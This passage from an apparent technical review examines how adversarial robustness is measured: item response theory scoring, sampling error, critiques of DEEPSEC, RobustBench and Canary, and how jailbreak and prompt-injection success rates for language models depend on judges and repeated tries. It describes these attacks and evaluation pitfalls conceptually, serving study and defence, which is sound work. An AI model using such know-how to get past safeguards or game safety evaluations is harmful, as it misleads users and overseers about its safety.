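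A program estimates these quantities together from the table of results. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so ability has no natural zero, and an ability of 0.9 doesn't mean 90% robust accuracy.

Once the program has settled on the attack parameters, a model's ability estimate depends on its results only through

$$W_i = \sum_j a_j x_{ij},$$

where $x_{ij}$ is 1 if the model resisted attack $j$ and 0 if it failed. This is because $\theta_i W_i$ is the only term in the logarithm of the likelihood that contains both the ability and the results. If every model faces every attack, IRT therefore ranks the models by a weighted count of the attacks they resisted, and difficulty doesn't affect the order.

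*Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (Cardoso, Santos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three test takers each answer three of five questions correctly. Item response theory (IRT) gives them scores of 3.46, 3.17 and 3.06, and the highest goes to someone who missed the hardest question. The discriminations of the questions each person got right add up to 4.21, 3.98 and 3.77, which puts them in the same order. The example uses a three-parameter model, which also allows for lucky guesses, so the rule that scores follow this sum holds only approximately.

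An IRT score is closer to a weighted mean than to a worst case. An attack that breaks every model can't affect the ranking. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) removes items on which all models get the same result, because such items don't distinguish between models. That makes sense for comparing models, but a defense could rank first even though one of the attacks breaks it on every image.

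IRT is most useful when the table has gaps. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) simulated eight security products facing six types of attack, with a third of the combinations missing and some products tested mainly on easy attacks. Ranking by simple averages had a correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, while IRT recovered it perfectly. In another simulation, where every system took every test, both methods recovered the true ranking perfectly. The simulated results were generated with IRT's two-parameter formula, so conditions were ideal for IRT. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) describes a related problem in security testing, where evaluators often make their attacks harder or easier to suit each model. Average success rates then partly reflect the choice of attacks.

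### Do attacks meet IRT's assumptions?

*CANARY* lists three assumptions behind IRT: that all the items measure one underlying trait (unidimensionality), that nothing else links a model's results on different items (local independence), and that higher ability raises the expected score (monotonicity). Attacks that exploit different weaknesses can violate all three.

An IRT model with one underlying trait gives each network a single ability. If all discriminations are positive, the network with the higher ability must have the better chance against every attack. Random self-ensemble did much better than Convex under NES (79.7% against 44.0%) but worse under BIM (23.5% against 34.3%). These figures come from 10,000 images, so chance can't explain the reversal, and no single ability per network can fit both results. An assessor can look for such reversals in any table of results without fitting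 an IRT model. *CANARY* scores white-box and black-box robustness separately, and the vision transformer ranks third of 15 models on one and eleventh on the other.

Safety tests for language models show the same problem. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analyzed 81 models' responses to 398 prompts from HarmBench, a set of requests that a safe model should refuse. They hid a fifth of the results, fitted IRT models to the rest and checked how well each predicted the hidden ones. The best IRT model with one trait gave the actual outcomes a geometric mean probability of 72%. This rose to 77% with separate traits for direct requests, requests inside a longer context and requests for copyrighted text.

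Much of the difference seems to come from the copyright requests, whose results depend partly on what a model has memorized. Without them, adding a second trait raised the typical probability only from about 75% to 76%, though it helped in all five random splits of the data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a clearer division across eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variation in models' abilities, and three explained 77%.

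**Local independence** requires that, among models of equal ability, resisting one attack does not make a model more likely to resist another. Near-identical attacks such as BIM and MIM violate this requirement, because a model that flattens its gradients tends to resist both. IRT then counts the same strength or weakness twice, which gives whatever those attacks measure too much weight in the ability score and makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

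**Monotonicity.** Improving one result can make another worse. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, for example, larger $\ell_\infty$ training budgets eventually lowered the average score on unfamiliar attacks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Scores on the benchmarks for these two behaviors had correlations of −0.67 to −0.77.

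An item has negative discrimination if models that are stronger overall do worse on it. Cardoso and colleagues note that testers normally discard such items, because in an exam they usually indicate a badly written question. In a robustness test, discarding them could remove the most important evidence. If many models in a comparison mask their gradients, they will do well against most gradient attacks and badly against Square Attack. The fitting program could then give Square Attack negative discrimination, and a tester who followed the usual practice would drop the one attack that exposed the masking.

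Using several traits can solve the problem of fit, but it doesn't produce a single ranking unless someone decides how much each trait should count.

### Too few models

A robustness comparison may include only 15 models, far fewer than the thousands of test takers in an exam. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations under 18,000 conditions based on six language-model benchmarks. The estimation methods that can handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings when there were few models or when abilities didn't follow a normal distribution.

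Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked this on real data by randomly splitting their pool of up to 192 models in half. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and re-estimated their discrimination in the other. On HarmBench, these items kept only 38% of their discrimination. Adding statistical assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 76%. An IRT ranking weights items by their discrimination, so a comparison of 15 models should show how much the ranking changes when the evaluator leaves out a few models.

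### Sampling error and close places

Robust accuracy on a test set also depends on which images happen to be in it. If a model has accuracy $p$ on $n$ randomly chosen images, the standard error, or typical size of the chance error, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* uses 1,000 images for ImageNet. At 60% robust accuracy, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 1000}$, or about 1.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 63%. With 10,000 images, as in the paper's CIFAR-10 tests, the interval is about 59% to 61%.

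Small gaps between neighbors on a ranking may therefore be due to chance. Suppose ten models all have a true robust accuracy of 50%, and a tester measures each on a different set of 1,000 images. The best and worst scores will typically be about five points apart, so the ranking will place one model first even though all ten are equally robust. Zhou, Huang and colleagues note in *Lost in Benchmarks?* that language-model benchmarks also separate the top models poorly.

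Testing every model on the same images helps, because a difficult set then lowers all the scores. The chance error in the difference depends on how often two models disagree. If only model X is right on $u$ images and only model Y is right on $v$, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{u + v - \frac{(u-v)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose X scores 60% and Y scores 58% on the same 1,000 images. If only X is right on $u = 50$ images and only Y is right on $v = 30$, the standard error of the difference is 0.9 points, so the two-point lead is probably real. If $u$ is 220 and $v$ is 200, the standard error is 2.0 points and the lead could easily be chance. The published accuracies are the same in both cases, so a reader needs the per-image results to tell which case applies. When the results don't show which model is better, a leaderboard should list the two as tied.

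These intervals apply to one trained network. Showing that one training method is better than another also requires several training runs of each, because the random seed alone can change the result, as with TRADES.

A confidence interval doesn't account for a weak attack either. Testing 100,000 images instead of 1,000 with the same weak attack only gives a more precise estimate of a figure that is too high.

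## Three image-classification platforms judged by the criteria

DEEPSEC, RobustBench and Canary each fix most of a robustness test in advance: which attacks run, at what budget, against which models, and how the results become a score. DEEPSEC was built mainly for breadth, RobustBench to provide one reliable test, and Canary to put very different networks on a common scale.

### DEEPSEC's design and conclusions

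Researchers at Zhejiang University presented DEEPSEC at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019. It includes 16 attacks and 13 defenses, which make 208 possible pairs. The experiments used the MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets.

To test a defense, the team ran the attacks against an undefended network. They kept the altered images that fooled it, ran the defended network on them, and counted how many it misclassified. They then averaged the results over all the attacks.

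DEEPSEC concluded that all the defenses were "more or less" effective. On CIFAR-10, NAT, an early form of adversarial training that uses weaker attacks than PGD, had the highest average. PGD-based adversarial training scored lower, although it had held up well when other researchers attacked it.

### Carlini's five objections

Carlini (2019) made five objections to this work in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* and also presented them as a poster at the conference where DEEPSEC appeared.

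The first problem is that DEEPSEC never ran its attacks on the defended networks. It described its tests as white-box, but its attacker could not compute a defended network's gradients or even query it. Carlini calls this a transfer-only test, meaning that the attacks were built against a different network. A white-box attack doesn't have to be adapted to the defense, but it does have to run on the defended network.

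The same fault makes DEEPSEC less complete than it looks. In a coverage table with one row for each level of attacker knowledge, all 16 of its attacks would go in the transfer row, and the white-box, confidence-value and label-only rows would be empty.

DEEPSEC also distorted the comparison between attacks by keeping only the images that fooled the undefended network. LLC is an attack that pushes an image in one step toward the class the model considers least likely, and ILLC repeats that step many times. ILLC is much stronger, but DEEPSEC gave it a success rate of only 16.3% against PGD-based adversarial training, compared with 39% for LLC. The rates have different denominators because LLC had fooled the undefended network on just 134 of 1,000 images, while ILLC had fooled it on all 1,000. LLC therefore succeeded on about 52 images and ILLC on 163.

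The second objection is that the code was faulty. Carlini compared four of the attacks with other implementations or published results. JSMA, one of the four, makes large changes to a few chosen pixels.

| Attack | Success rate in DEEPSEC | Success rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.4% | 66% (Carlini's code, same model) |
| JSMA | 76% | 95% (CleverHans code) |
| BIM | 75.6% | 100% (earlier paper) |
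| PGD | 82.4% | 100% (earlier paper) |

Carlini also found three errors in DEEPSEC's PGD-based adversarial training. DEEPSEC trained partly on unaltered images, though the method uses only adversarial examples. It also used a small network when the method needs a large one, and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83. These errors could explain why the weaker form of adversarial training performed better.

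A faulty attack implementation makes every defense look stronger than it is, while a faulty defense implementation makes the defense method look weaker, so readers can't correct the results by adjusting them all in the same direction. Carlini found at least one significant flaw in every implementation examined, but 12 attacks and 12 defenses remained unexamined.

The third objection is that DEEPSEC averaged results over attacks. Its averages also mixed threat models, weighting each by the number of attacks of that kind the platform happened to include. Carlini calculates that the average describes an attacker who picks a threat model at random, choosing $\ell_\infty$ 50% of the time, $\ell_2$ 45% and $\ell_0$ 5%, and then picks a random attack of that kind. With these weights, a defense that failed against every $\ell_0$ attack would lose at most five points.

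The fourth objection is statistical, mainly that DEEPSEC reports no measure of variation. Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times and got an average success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of $6.8 \times \sqrt{2}$, or about 9.6 points. If other attacks vary as much, two success rates must differ by about 19 points to be significantly different at the usual 95% level. Many of DEEPSEC's comparisons involved smaller gaps. Chance can't explain the weak FGSM result, however, because the 66% from Carlini's own code is almost five standard deviations above DEEPSEC's average.

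Finally, Carlini objects to the conclusion that all 13 defenses are more or less effective. This was false, because most of them had 0% robust accuracy against the best attacks known at the time. The results support conclusions only about attackers who cannot query the defended model and do not adapt to it.

Some of the perturbation budgets were also too large to support any conclusion. On CIFAR-10, DEEPSEC used $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three and six times the usual 8/255. Some other tests used budgets up to 0.6, more than enough for an attacker to turn every picture solid gray. On MNIST, attackers succeeded less often with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2. Plotting accuracy against budget would have exposed the problem before publication.

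Carlini's complaint about threat models is less convincing. PGD-based adversarial training was claimed to be robust only to small $\ell_\infty$ changes, so Carlini calls it unfair to test the method against $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$ attacks. But someone choosing a defense may well want to know how it handles changes it was not designed for. The fault lies more in averaging those results with the others without telling the reader, and Carlini does ask evaluators to state explicitly when they depart from a defense's threat model.

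### The reply from DEEPSEC's builders

DEEPSEC's builders replied on the project's issue tracker, arguing among other things that nobody can prove a given adaptive attack is the best one.

The point is true but does little to defend the results. A tester can lower the upper bound on robust accuracy without proving that no better attack exists. Carlini's first objection also did not depend on adaptive attacks. Running the platform's existing attacks, unmodified, on each defended network would have answered it.

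Carlini advised against using the platform until someone had checked the rest of its code. Ecosyste.ms' *DEEPSEC* page, which tracks the project's public code, lists the last change as May 21, 2019, the month of the critique. It showed 15 issues still open at its last update in August 2024.

DEEPSEC's breadth could not make up for its weak validity because all its attacks shared the same fault. Adding more attacks run in the same way would only have shown in more detail how well adversarial examples transfer, which is the only use Carlini allows for the main results. A single correct PGD attack run directly on each defense would have been a better measure of robustness.

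### RobustBench's leaderboards

RobustBench takes nearly the opposite approach. Croce and colleagues run one standard test, AutoAttack, and admit only models on which they expect it to be reliable. They keep separate leaderboards for different datasets and threat models. In the 2021 version of their paper, the leaderboards had the following numbers of entries.

| Threat model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
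|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 63 | 14 | 6 |
| $\ell_2$ | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Common corruptions | 15 | 4 | 7 |

The $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet, and the $\ell_2$ budget is 0.5. The corruption leaderboards report a model's average accuracy on images with ordinary damage such as blur or noise. They involve no attacker, so a high rank there is not evidence of adversarial robustness.

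Half of the 127 entries were on one board, CIFAR-10 under $\ell_\infty$ changes. People who cite "the RobustBench score" usually mean the score on this board, so the benchmark is narrower in practice than the list of boards suggests.

A new RobustBench entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained network, and the RobustBench team runs AutoAttack on the network independently. While waiting for the network, the team may post the designer's own AutoAttack result, but marks it as unverified and can remove it later. AutoAttack's software also warns users when a model seems to break the admission rules, and the Square Attack flag marks entries whose scores may be too high.

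The flag is sensible, but a defense that weakened all four of AutoAttack's components equally would not trigger it.

### The leading entries

The top three models on the CIFAR-10 $\ell_\infty$ leaderboard in 2021 came from two papers, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (March 2021) and *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (October 2020).

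| Entry | Extra real images in training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fixing Data Augmentation* | Yes | 92.23% | 66.58% | 66.56% |
| *Uncovering the Limits* | Yes | 91.10% | 65.88% | 65.87% |
| *Fixing Data Augmentation* | No | 88.50% | 64.64% | 64.58% |

The top two models differ by 0.7 points, or 70 of the 10,000 test images. Whether this could be chance depends on how many images exactly one of them gets right. If it's 1,000, the standard error of the difference is 0.3 points and the lead is probably real. If it's 3,000, the standard error is 0.55 points and the lead could easily be luck. The leaderboard doesn't show this number.

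The column for extra data matters because more training images raise both clean and robust accuracy. The first and third rows differ in data as well as in network size. Comparing training methods therefore requires entries that used the same data and architecture, which are fairly easy to find with the leaderboard's search function.

Scores have risen since then. Bartoldson and colleagues reported about 74% under AutoAttack in the same CIFAR-10 setting in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024).

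In 2021, the best entries on the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ boards were still versions of PGD-based adversarial training, with additions such as extra data and averaging the network's parameters over training. This useful finding depended on having one trustworthy test, because many published robustness figures were far too high.

A leaderboard rank omits much that a user might care about. When Croce and colleagues analyzed the submitted networks, most of those with $\ell_\infty$ training were badly underconfident. The average gap between their confidence and their accuracy was 21 percentage points, compared with 4 for an ordinary network. Robustness also varied greatly between classes and was especially low for deer under $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

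### Are RobustBench's attacks realistic?

Lorenz, Strassel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a Suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, doubt that people can learn much about practical applications from the CIFAR-10 ranking. They argue that AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255 alters images so strongly that simple detection programs, and even human observers, can detect almost all of the altered images. In their experiments, other attacks succeeded about as often and were much harder to detect.

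They also doubt that results on CIFAR-10's 32×32-pixel images carry over to larger ones. Gradient-based attacks seem to become even easier to detect as resolution increases.

A defender of RobustBench can answer that a detector is another defense and needs its own test. AutoAttack is designed only to change the classifier's label, not to evade a detector. An attacker who knows about the detector will try to fool both, as Tramèr and colleagues did when they reduced one detector's success rate to zero. Because other attacks are harder to detect, it is also risky to rely on a detector that works well against AutoAttack.

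It is harder to decide how large the budget should be. RobustBench's budgets are meant to leave the correct label unchanged, but they don't require the change to be invisible. If a photograph of a truck looks noisy but a person can still see the truck, a classifier that labels it "ostrich" has made a mistake. Li and colleagues, in their review of robustness indicators, take the stricter view that visible tampering makes a result meaningless.

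Even the weaker requirement seems to fail for some images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated from a small human study that people's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images levels off near 90%, because some of the altered images no longer show the original class. If so, the last ten points or so of robust accuracy at this budget do not measure robustness, and a model that reached 100% would be matching some labels that people consider wrong. This matters little for comparing models at 65% and 75%, but will matter more as scores rise.

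Lorenz and colleagues' complaint about resolution applies mainly to people who cite only the CIFAR-10 board. RobustBench also covers ImageNet, with half the perturbation budget, though that board had only six $\ell_\infty$ entries in 2021. Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was strongly related to robust accuracy on variations of the dataset, but those images are just as small, so the finding doesn't address the complaint.

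RobustBench is therefore useful for comparing how well training methods resist small, precisely defined changes, but it is a poor predictor of how a product will fare against real attackers. Its builders also warn that good performance on the benchmark does not guarantee a model's safety in deployment.

### Canary's test of 15 networks

Canary, released in 2023 by a team at the Beijing Institute of Technology, combines a large software library with a new scoring method. The paper *CANARY* describes 30 built-in attacks, half white-box and half black-box, along with 18 models and 26 metrics. Its main experiment ran 20 attacks against 15 ImageNet networks, ranging from AlexNet, a 2012 convolutional network, to recent vision transformers.

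The abstract of *CANARY* gives 12 white-box and 12 black-box attacks, 24 in total, but the results include 20. Eight are white-box only, eight are black-box only, and four can serve as either. Counting those four twice would explain the difference.

Canary adjusted the strength of each attack separately, to show it at its best without distorting the images more than necessary. It increased the perturbation as long as this clearly raised the misclassification rate, and reduced it when a smaller change worked about as well. The resulting perturbation limits differed widely. FGSM changed pixels by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels, while PGD changed them by only one level and still fooled the networks more often (96.4% against 79.1%).

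These results pass two basic checks on attack strength. Iterative attacks beat the single-step attack, and each of the 15 networks made more errors under white-box attacks than under black-box ones. However, some of the black-box attacks had few queries. HopSkipJump, which uses only the predicted labels, had about 200 queries per image, while Carlini and colleagues' guidance mentions black-box attacks that need more than 100,000.

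Because the budgets differ, a network's average misclassification rate in Canary does not correspond to robust accuracy at any particular $\epsilon$. Averaging over attacks also hides how badly all the networks did against the strongest ones. NI-FGSM, an iterative attack with momentum, fooled the networks 97.2% of the time on average with a change of one brightness level, and 100.0% of the time with a change of 16 levels. If the second figure is a plain average over the 15 networks, none of them can have resisted the attack on more than 1% of images.

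Nearly all of the differences in Canary's white-box ranking come from attacks that were weaker or that worked less well on some networks. Canary's scale runs from 0 for the lowest-scoring network to 1 for the highest, so EfficientNetV2's white-box score of 1.00 means only that the other 14 networks did worse. White-box attacks still fooled it on 82.1% of images.

### How the ranks shift

*CANARY* ranks the networks in two ways, by misclassification rate and by a score from item response theory. It does this separately for white-box and black-box attacks. In the table below, 15 is the most robust network and 1 is the least.

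| Ranking | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt | EfficientNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 6 | 14 | 15 |
| White-box, misclassification | 14 | 11 | 15 |
| White-box, item response score | 13 | 6 | 15 |
| Black-box, misclassification | 8 | 14 | 15 |
| Black-box, item response score | 5 | 12 | 14 |

EfficientNetV2 ranks at or near the top throughout. By both measures, the vision transformer ranks above ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, under white-box attacks and below it under black-box attacks. When networks are ranked by item response score, the transformer moves eight places between the two settings and ConvNeXt moves six, while no other network moves more than three.

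A company that publishes its model's parameters could therefore reasonably read the table differently from one that only answers queries. But the transformer's high white-box rank is weak evidence that it is robust. When Bai and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a different vision transformer without adversarial training, its robust accuracy was zero at a budget of 4/255. Most of Canary's gradient attacks date from years when convolutional networks were the usual target, and they may suit transformers less well. A tester could check this by tuning a few of the attacks on the transformer and seeing whether it still ranks high.

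ConvNeXt's white-box rank also depends heavily on the metric. The item response score includes measurements besides the misclassification rate, such as how much an attack shifts the network's confidence. White-box attacks fooled ConvNeXt and Swin Transformer at almost the same rate, 91.6% and 91.9%, but ConvNeXt scored 0.31 and Swin Transformer 0.59. The difference in scores is irrelevant to a reader who cares only whether the network's answer is right.

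Some of the ranks are separated by tiny differences in misclassification rate. Under black-box attacks, the five networks in places 7 to 11 had rates between 49.0% and 50.9%. The vision transformer is one of them, and a rate one percentage point lower would have moved it up two places.

The black-box scores also follow clean accuracy closely, with a rank correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.62 for the white-box scores (both calculated from the published ranks). The black-box scores could still be right, since a network that classifies ordinary images well may also be harder to fool with few queries. But someone who already knows the clean accuracies learns fairly little from the black-box ranking. The networks also differ in size and training, so neither ranking isolates the effect of architecture.

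### Canary and defended models

The abstract describes a fair way to measure models with different structures and defenses, but the 15 networks in the results are all standard architectures, and no table lists a defended version of any of them. The paper describes ten built-in defenses, including four kinds of adversarial training, but the project's website, *Canary Freamwork*, marks both defense methods and defense metrics as "Planned".

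The experiment therefore supports claims about architectures much better than claims about defenses. Ordinary networks have gradients that attacks can use, so the test doesn't show how Canary would score a network that masks its gradients. Such a network would resist most of the white-box attacks, and a score based largely on those attacks could place it well above EfficientNetV2. Without defended networks, the scale also lacks a useful upper end, so a reader can't tell whether the gap between 0.31 and 0.76 is large compared with the gain from ordinary adversarial training.

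A small extra experiment would help with both problems. Canary's builders could add two networks: an adversarially trained one from RobustBench and one whose defense is known to work only by masking gradients. If the scoring is sound, the first should score far higher than all 15 current networks and the second should not. Adding AutoAttack to the 20 attacks would also let readers compare the results with RobustBench's.

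### Verdicts on the three platforms

These verdicts apply to the published experiments, because a careful user could run a better test with some of the same software.

| Platform | Validity | Universality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEEPSEC | **Poor.** The attacks never ran on the defended networks, all four that Carlini checked were faulty, and the main score is an average over threat models. | **Poor.** Transferred images run on any classifier, but their strength depends on how closely it resembles the undefended network. | **Broad list, narrow coverage.** It has 13 defenses, but all 16 attacks represent an attacker with no access to them. |
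| RobustBench | **Good for the models it admits.** It reports a per-image worst case, checks entries independently and flags suspicious ones. | **Limited on purpose.** It excludes randomized defenses and others that its standard test can't handle. | **Good for a narrow claim.** It covers small changes at fixed budgets, mostly on CIFAR-10, and leaves out spatial and semantic attacks. |
| Canary | **Mixed.** Most attacks work, but the scores average over different budgets and rank networks that have almost no worst-case robustness. | **Unproven.** It runs on convolutional networks and transformers, but may not test them equally hard, and its results include no defended network. | **Good for attacks and architectures, poor for defenses.** It ran 20 varied attacks on 15 networks, but only on ImageNet. |

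## Applying the criteria to tests of language models

A language model answers in free text, and people attack it in two main ways. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get content the developer has forbidden, such as help with a crime. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in material the model reads for the user, such as an email, to make the model do something the user didn't ask for. Validity, universality and completeness apply to both kinds of attack, but the definition of an adversarial example used for images does not fit either.

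That definition needs a distance, a budget and a correct label. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why jailbreaks have no natural distance or budget. Image tests limit how much the attacker can change the image so that the correct label stays the same. But a language model should never give instructions for building explosives, however someone words the request, so the attacker has no original input to stay close to. Researchers almost always let the attacker write anything. They still have to exclude trivial cases, such as a user who supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, and they have no agreed rule for doing so.

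There is no single correct label either, since a model can respond acceptably to a forbidden request in many ways. A judge therefore has to decide whether each attack succeeded. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model.

Measured robust accuracy on images is always an upper bound on the true value. An attack success rate on text is not a bound in either direction unless someone has checked the judge, because a weak attack makes the model look safer than it is, while a judge that counts harmless responses as successes makes it look less safe.

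### Refusal phrases and useless answers

The crudest judge searches a response for phrases such as "I cannot help with that" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed how badly this works in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They collected 1,361 responses from four models under 17 attacks, had five people rate how fully each attack had succeeded, and rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. They compared several automatic judges with the median human rating. The last column shows how well each judge's ranking of the attacks matched the human ranking for one of the models.

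| Judge | Average overstatement | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench's classifier | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.01 | 0.85 |

Searching for refusal phrases tended to rank the attacks in reverse order, whereas a constant overstatement would have left the ranking intact. Souly and colleagues found a likely reason by running 37 attacks on a model without safety training, which had no refusals to overcome. The attacks that best suppressed refusals in ordinary models tended to produce the worst answers from this one and to lower GPT-4o's score on harmless exam questions. An attack that stops a model from refusing can thus also stop it from giving a useful answer.

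StrongREJECT, the judge that the team built, is a language model with written scoring instructions. It decides whether the response is a refusal, rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5, and rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1. The score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

A refusal scores 0, and so does a rambling answer with the lowest rating on both scales. An answer rated 5 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. The formula doesn't measure whether the instructions would work, so a detailed, plausible answer can score highly even if it is wrong.

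*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), from the same month, defines success differently. To separate a model's safeguards from its abilities, it counts an attack as successful if the model clearly tried to do what the attacker wanted, even if the computer code it wrote is faulty. This definition suits someone who wants to know whether the safeguards held, while StrongREJECT's suits someone who wants to know how much an attacker gained today, so a report that mixes results from the two has no clear meaning.

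A benchmark's requests need checking as well as its judge. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a popular test set, asked for bomb-making instructions, so the set is less varied than its size suggests. Other sets include requests that no policy forbids, and a model's answer to a harmless question isn't evidence of a safety failure, however accurate the judge is.

### How often model-based judges are wrong

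Most researchers have replaced phrase lists with language-model judges, but the choice of judge still greatly affects the results. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models, using the same 50 requests for each. One attack had a success rate of 96.0% when judged by a list of refusal phrases, 62.7% by a trained classifier and 2.7% by a language model following StrongREJECT's instructions. It ranked first among the eight by the first two methods and last by the third. The team read 50 of the responses and found that 31 restated the request instead of answering it.

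The model-based judge scored another attack at 37.3% and the classifier scored it at 0%, so the model-based judge was not consistently the strictest of the three. Nguyen and colleagues did not validate either judge against human labels in this setting, so their figures show that the judges disagree but not which one is right.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) makes that comparison for four widely used judges, using 6,642 human labels. On sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, guessing would be right 50% of the time. Three of the judges had overall accuracies of 51%, 54% and 59%. Moving a judge's threshold for "harmful" did not help much. For one judge and one model, the chance that a harmful response scored higher than a harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack.

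The choice of responses may largely explain why these results differ from the high human agreement that earlier papers reported. The team labeled only responses that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, which left out nearly all the plain refusals. Suppose a judge classifies 900 obvious refusals and 100 difficult responses. If it gets all of the refusals and 55 of the difficult responses right, its accuracy is 95.5%, although it does little better than guessing on the difficult ones. The paper therefore doesn't show that judges are useless on an ordinary mix of responses, but whether an attack appears to work depends on how they classify the difficult ones.

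Judges' mistakes also add up when an attacker gets many tries. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and a model never gives a harmful one. After 100 independent tries at the same request, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. The tester would therefore report an attack success rate of about 63%, even though every response was harmless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this kind of inflation in practice. In one comparison, the attack that relied most on repeated tries had the highest reported success rate, but it had the lowest after the team multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful.

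Using several judges only partly solves the problem, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. The same paper provides a subset of 41 requests on which judges are more reliable, with an average accuracy of 70%. Using the subset improves validity but somewhat reduces completeness, since the hardest requests to judge may include serious harms.

Judges can also miss harmful responses. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that minor changes to the wording of responses, with no change in harmfulness, raised one judge's false negative rate by up to 24 percentage points. A model could therefore get a low attack success rate because the judge misses harmful responses written in that model's style.

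### When two attack success rates are comparable

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set out two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. *Conceptual coherence* requires the underlying quantities to be worth comparing. For example, two-year survival on a new drug is not worth comparing with three-year survival on an old one, however many patients took part. *Measurement validity* requires each rate to be an accurate estimate of its underlying quantity.

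To meet these conditions, testers first have to specify what they are estimating. Chouldechova and colleagues ask for a threat model with three parts: a precise criterion for success, the population of requests that the test set represents, and the attacker's constraints and resources. Testers also have to say how they combine the results of many tries at each request into one result.

Comparisons often fail on this last point. Many papers count a request as broken if any try succeeds. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

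$$1 - (1-p)^K.$$

If each try independently succeeds with probability $p = 0.05$, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. An attack with a reported success rate of 40% may therefore be no better per try than one with a reported rate of 5%.

This formula can't convert every rate to the same number of tries, because an average rate doesn't contain enough information. The table compares two models that each have a 5% success rate on a single try.

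| Tries per request | Every request succeeds 5% of the time | 5% of requests always succeed, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 5% |

Real models fall between these extremes. Chouldechova and colleagues varied how randomly a model chose its words and found that the success rate on a single try stayed near 20% at most settings. But the success rate over 49 tries rose with the randomness, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none. The only safe way to compare two attacks is to run both with the same number of tries, and preferably to plot success against the number of tries.

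Published comparisons have ignored the number of tries each attack gets. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an established one. The new attack had 392 responses per request to choose from, while the established one had a single final response. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

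The baseline also needs as many tries as the attack. In another study, 31% of unmodified requests succeeded against a Llama 2 model on one try, while the best of 17 attacks reached 88% with about 50 tries. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unmodified request 50 times, with the model set to give highly random responses, 83% succeeded. They used a different judge, so the five-point gap is approximate, but most of the attack's apparent advantage could have come from repetition.

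Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar effect at an ordinary level of randomness. On a single try, Llama 2 refused all 50 of their unmodified requests. After 100 tries per request, the success rate was 100% by refusal phrases, 50% by the model-based judge, and about 42% by the team's informal reading. They also reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing the number and arrangement of tries. One attack led by 32 points under the original rules and trailed by 50 under the new ones. Because they changed both at once, the result doesn't show how much of the reversal came from the number of tries alone.

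Rates based on equal numbers of tries can still mislead if the judge makes different errors on different models. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected reported rate is

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

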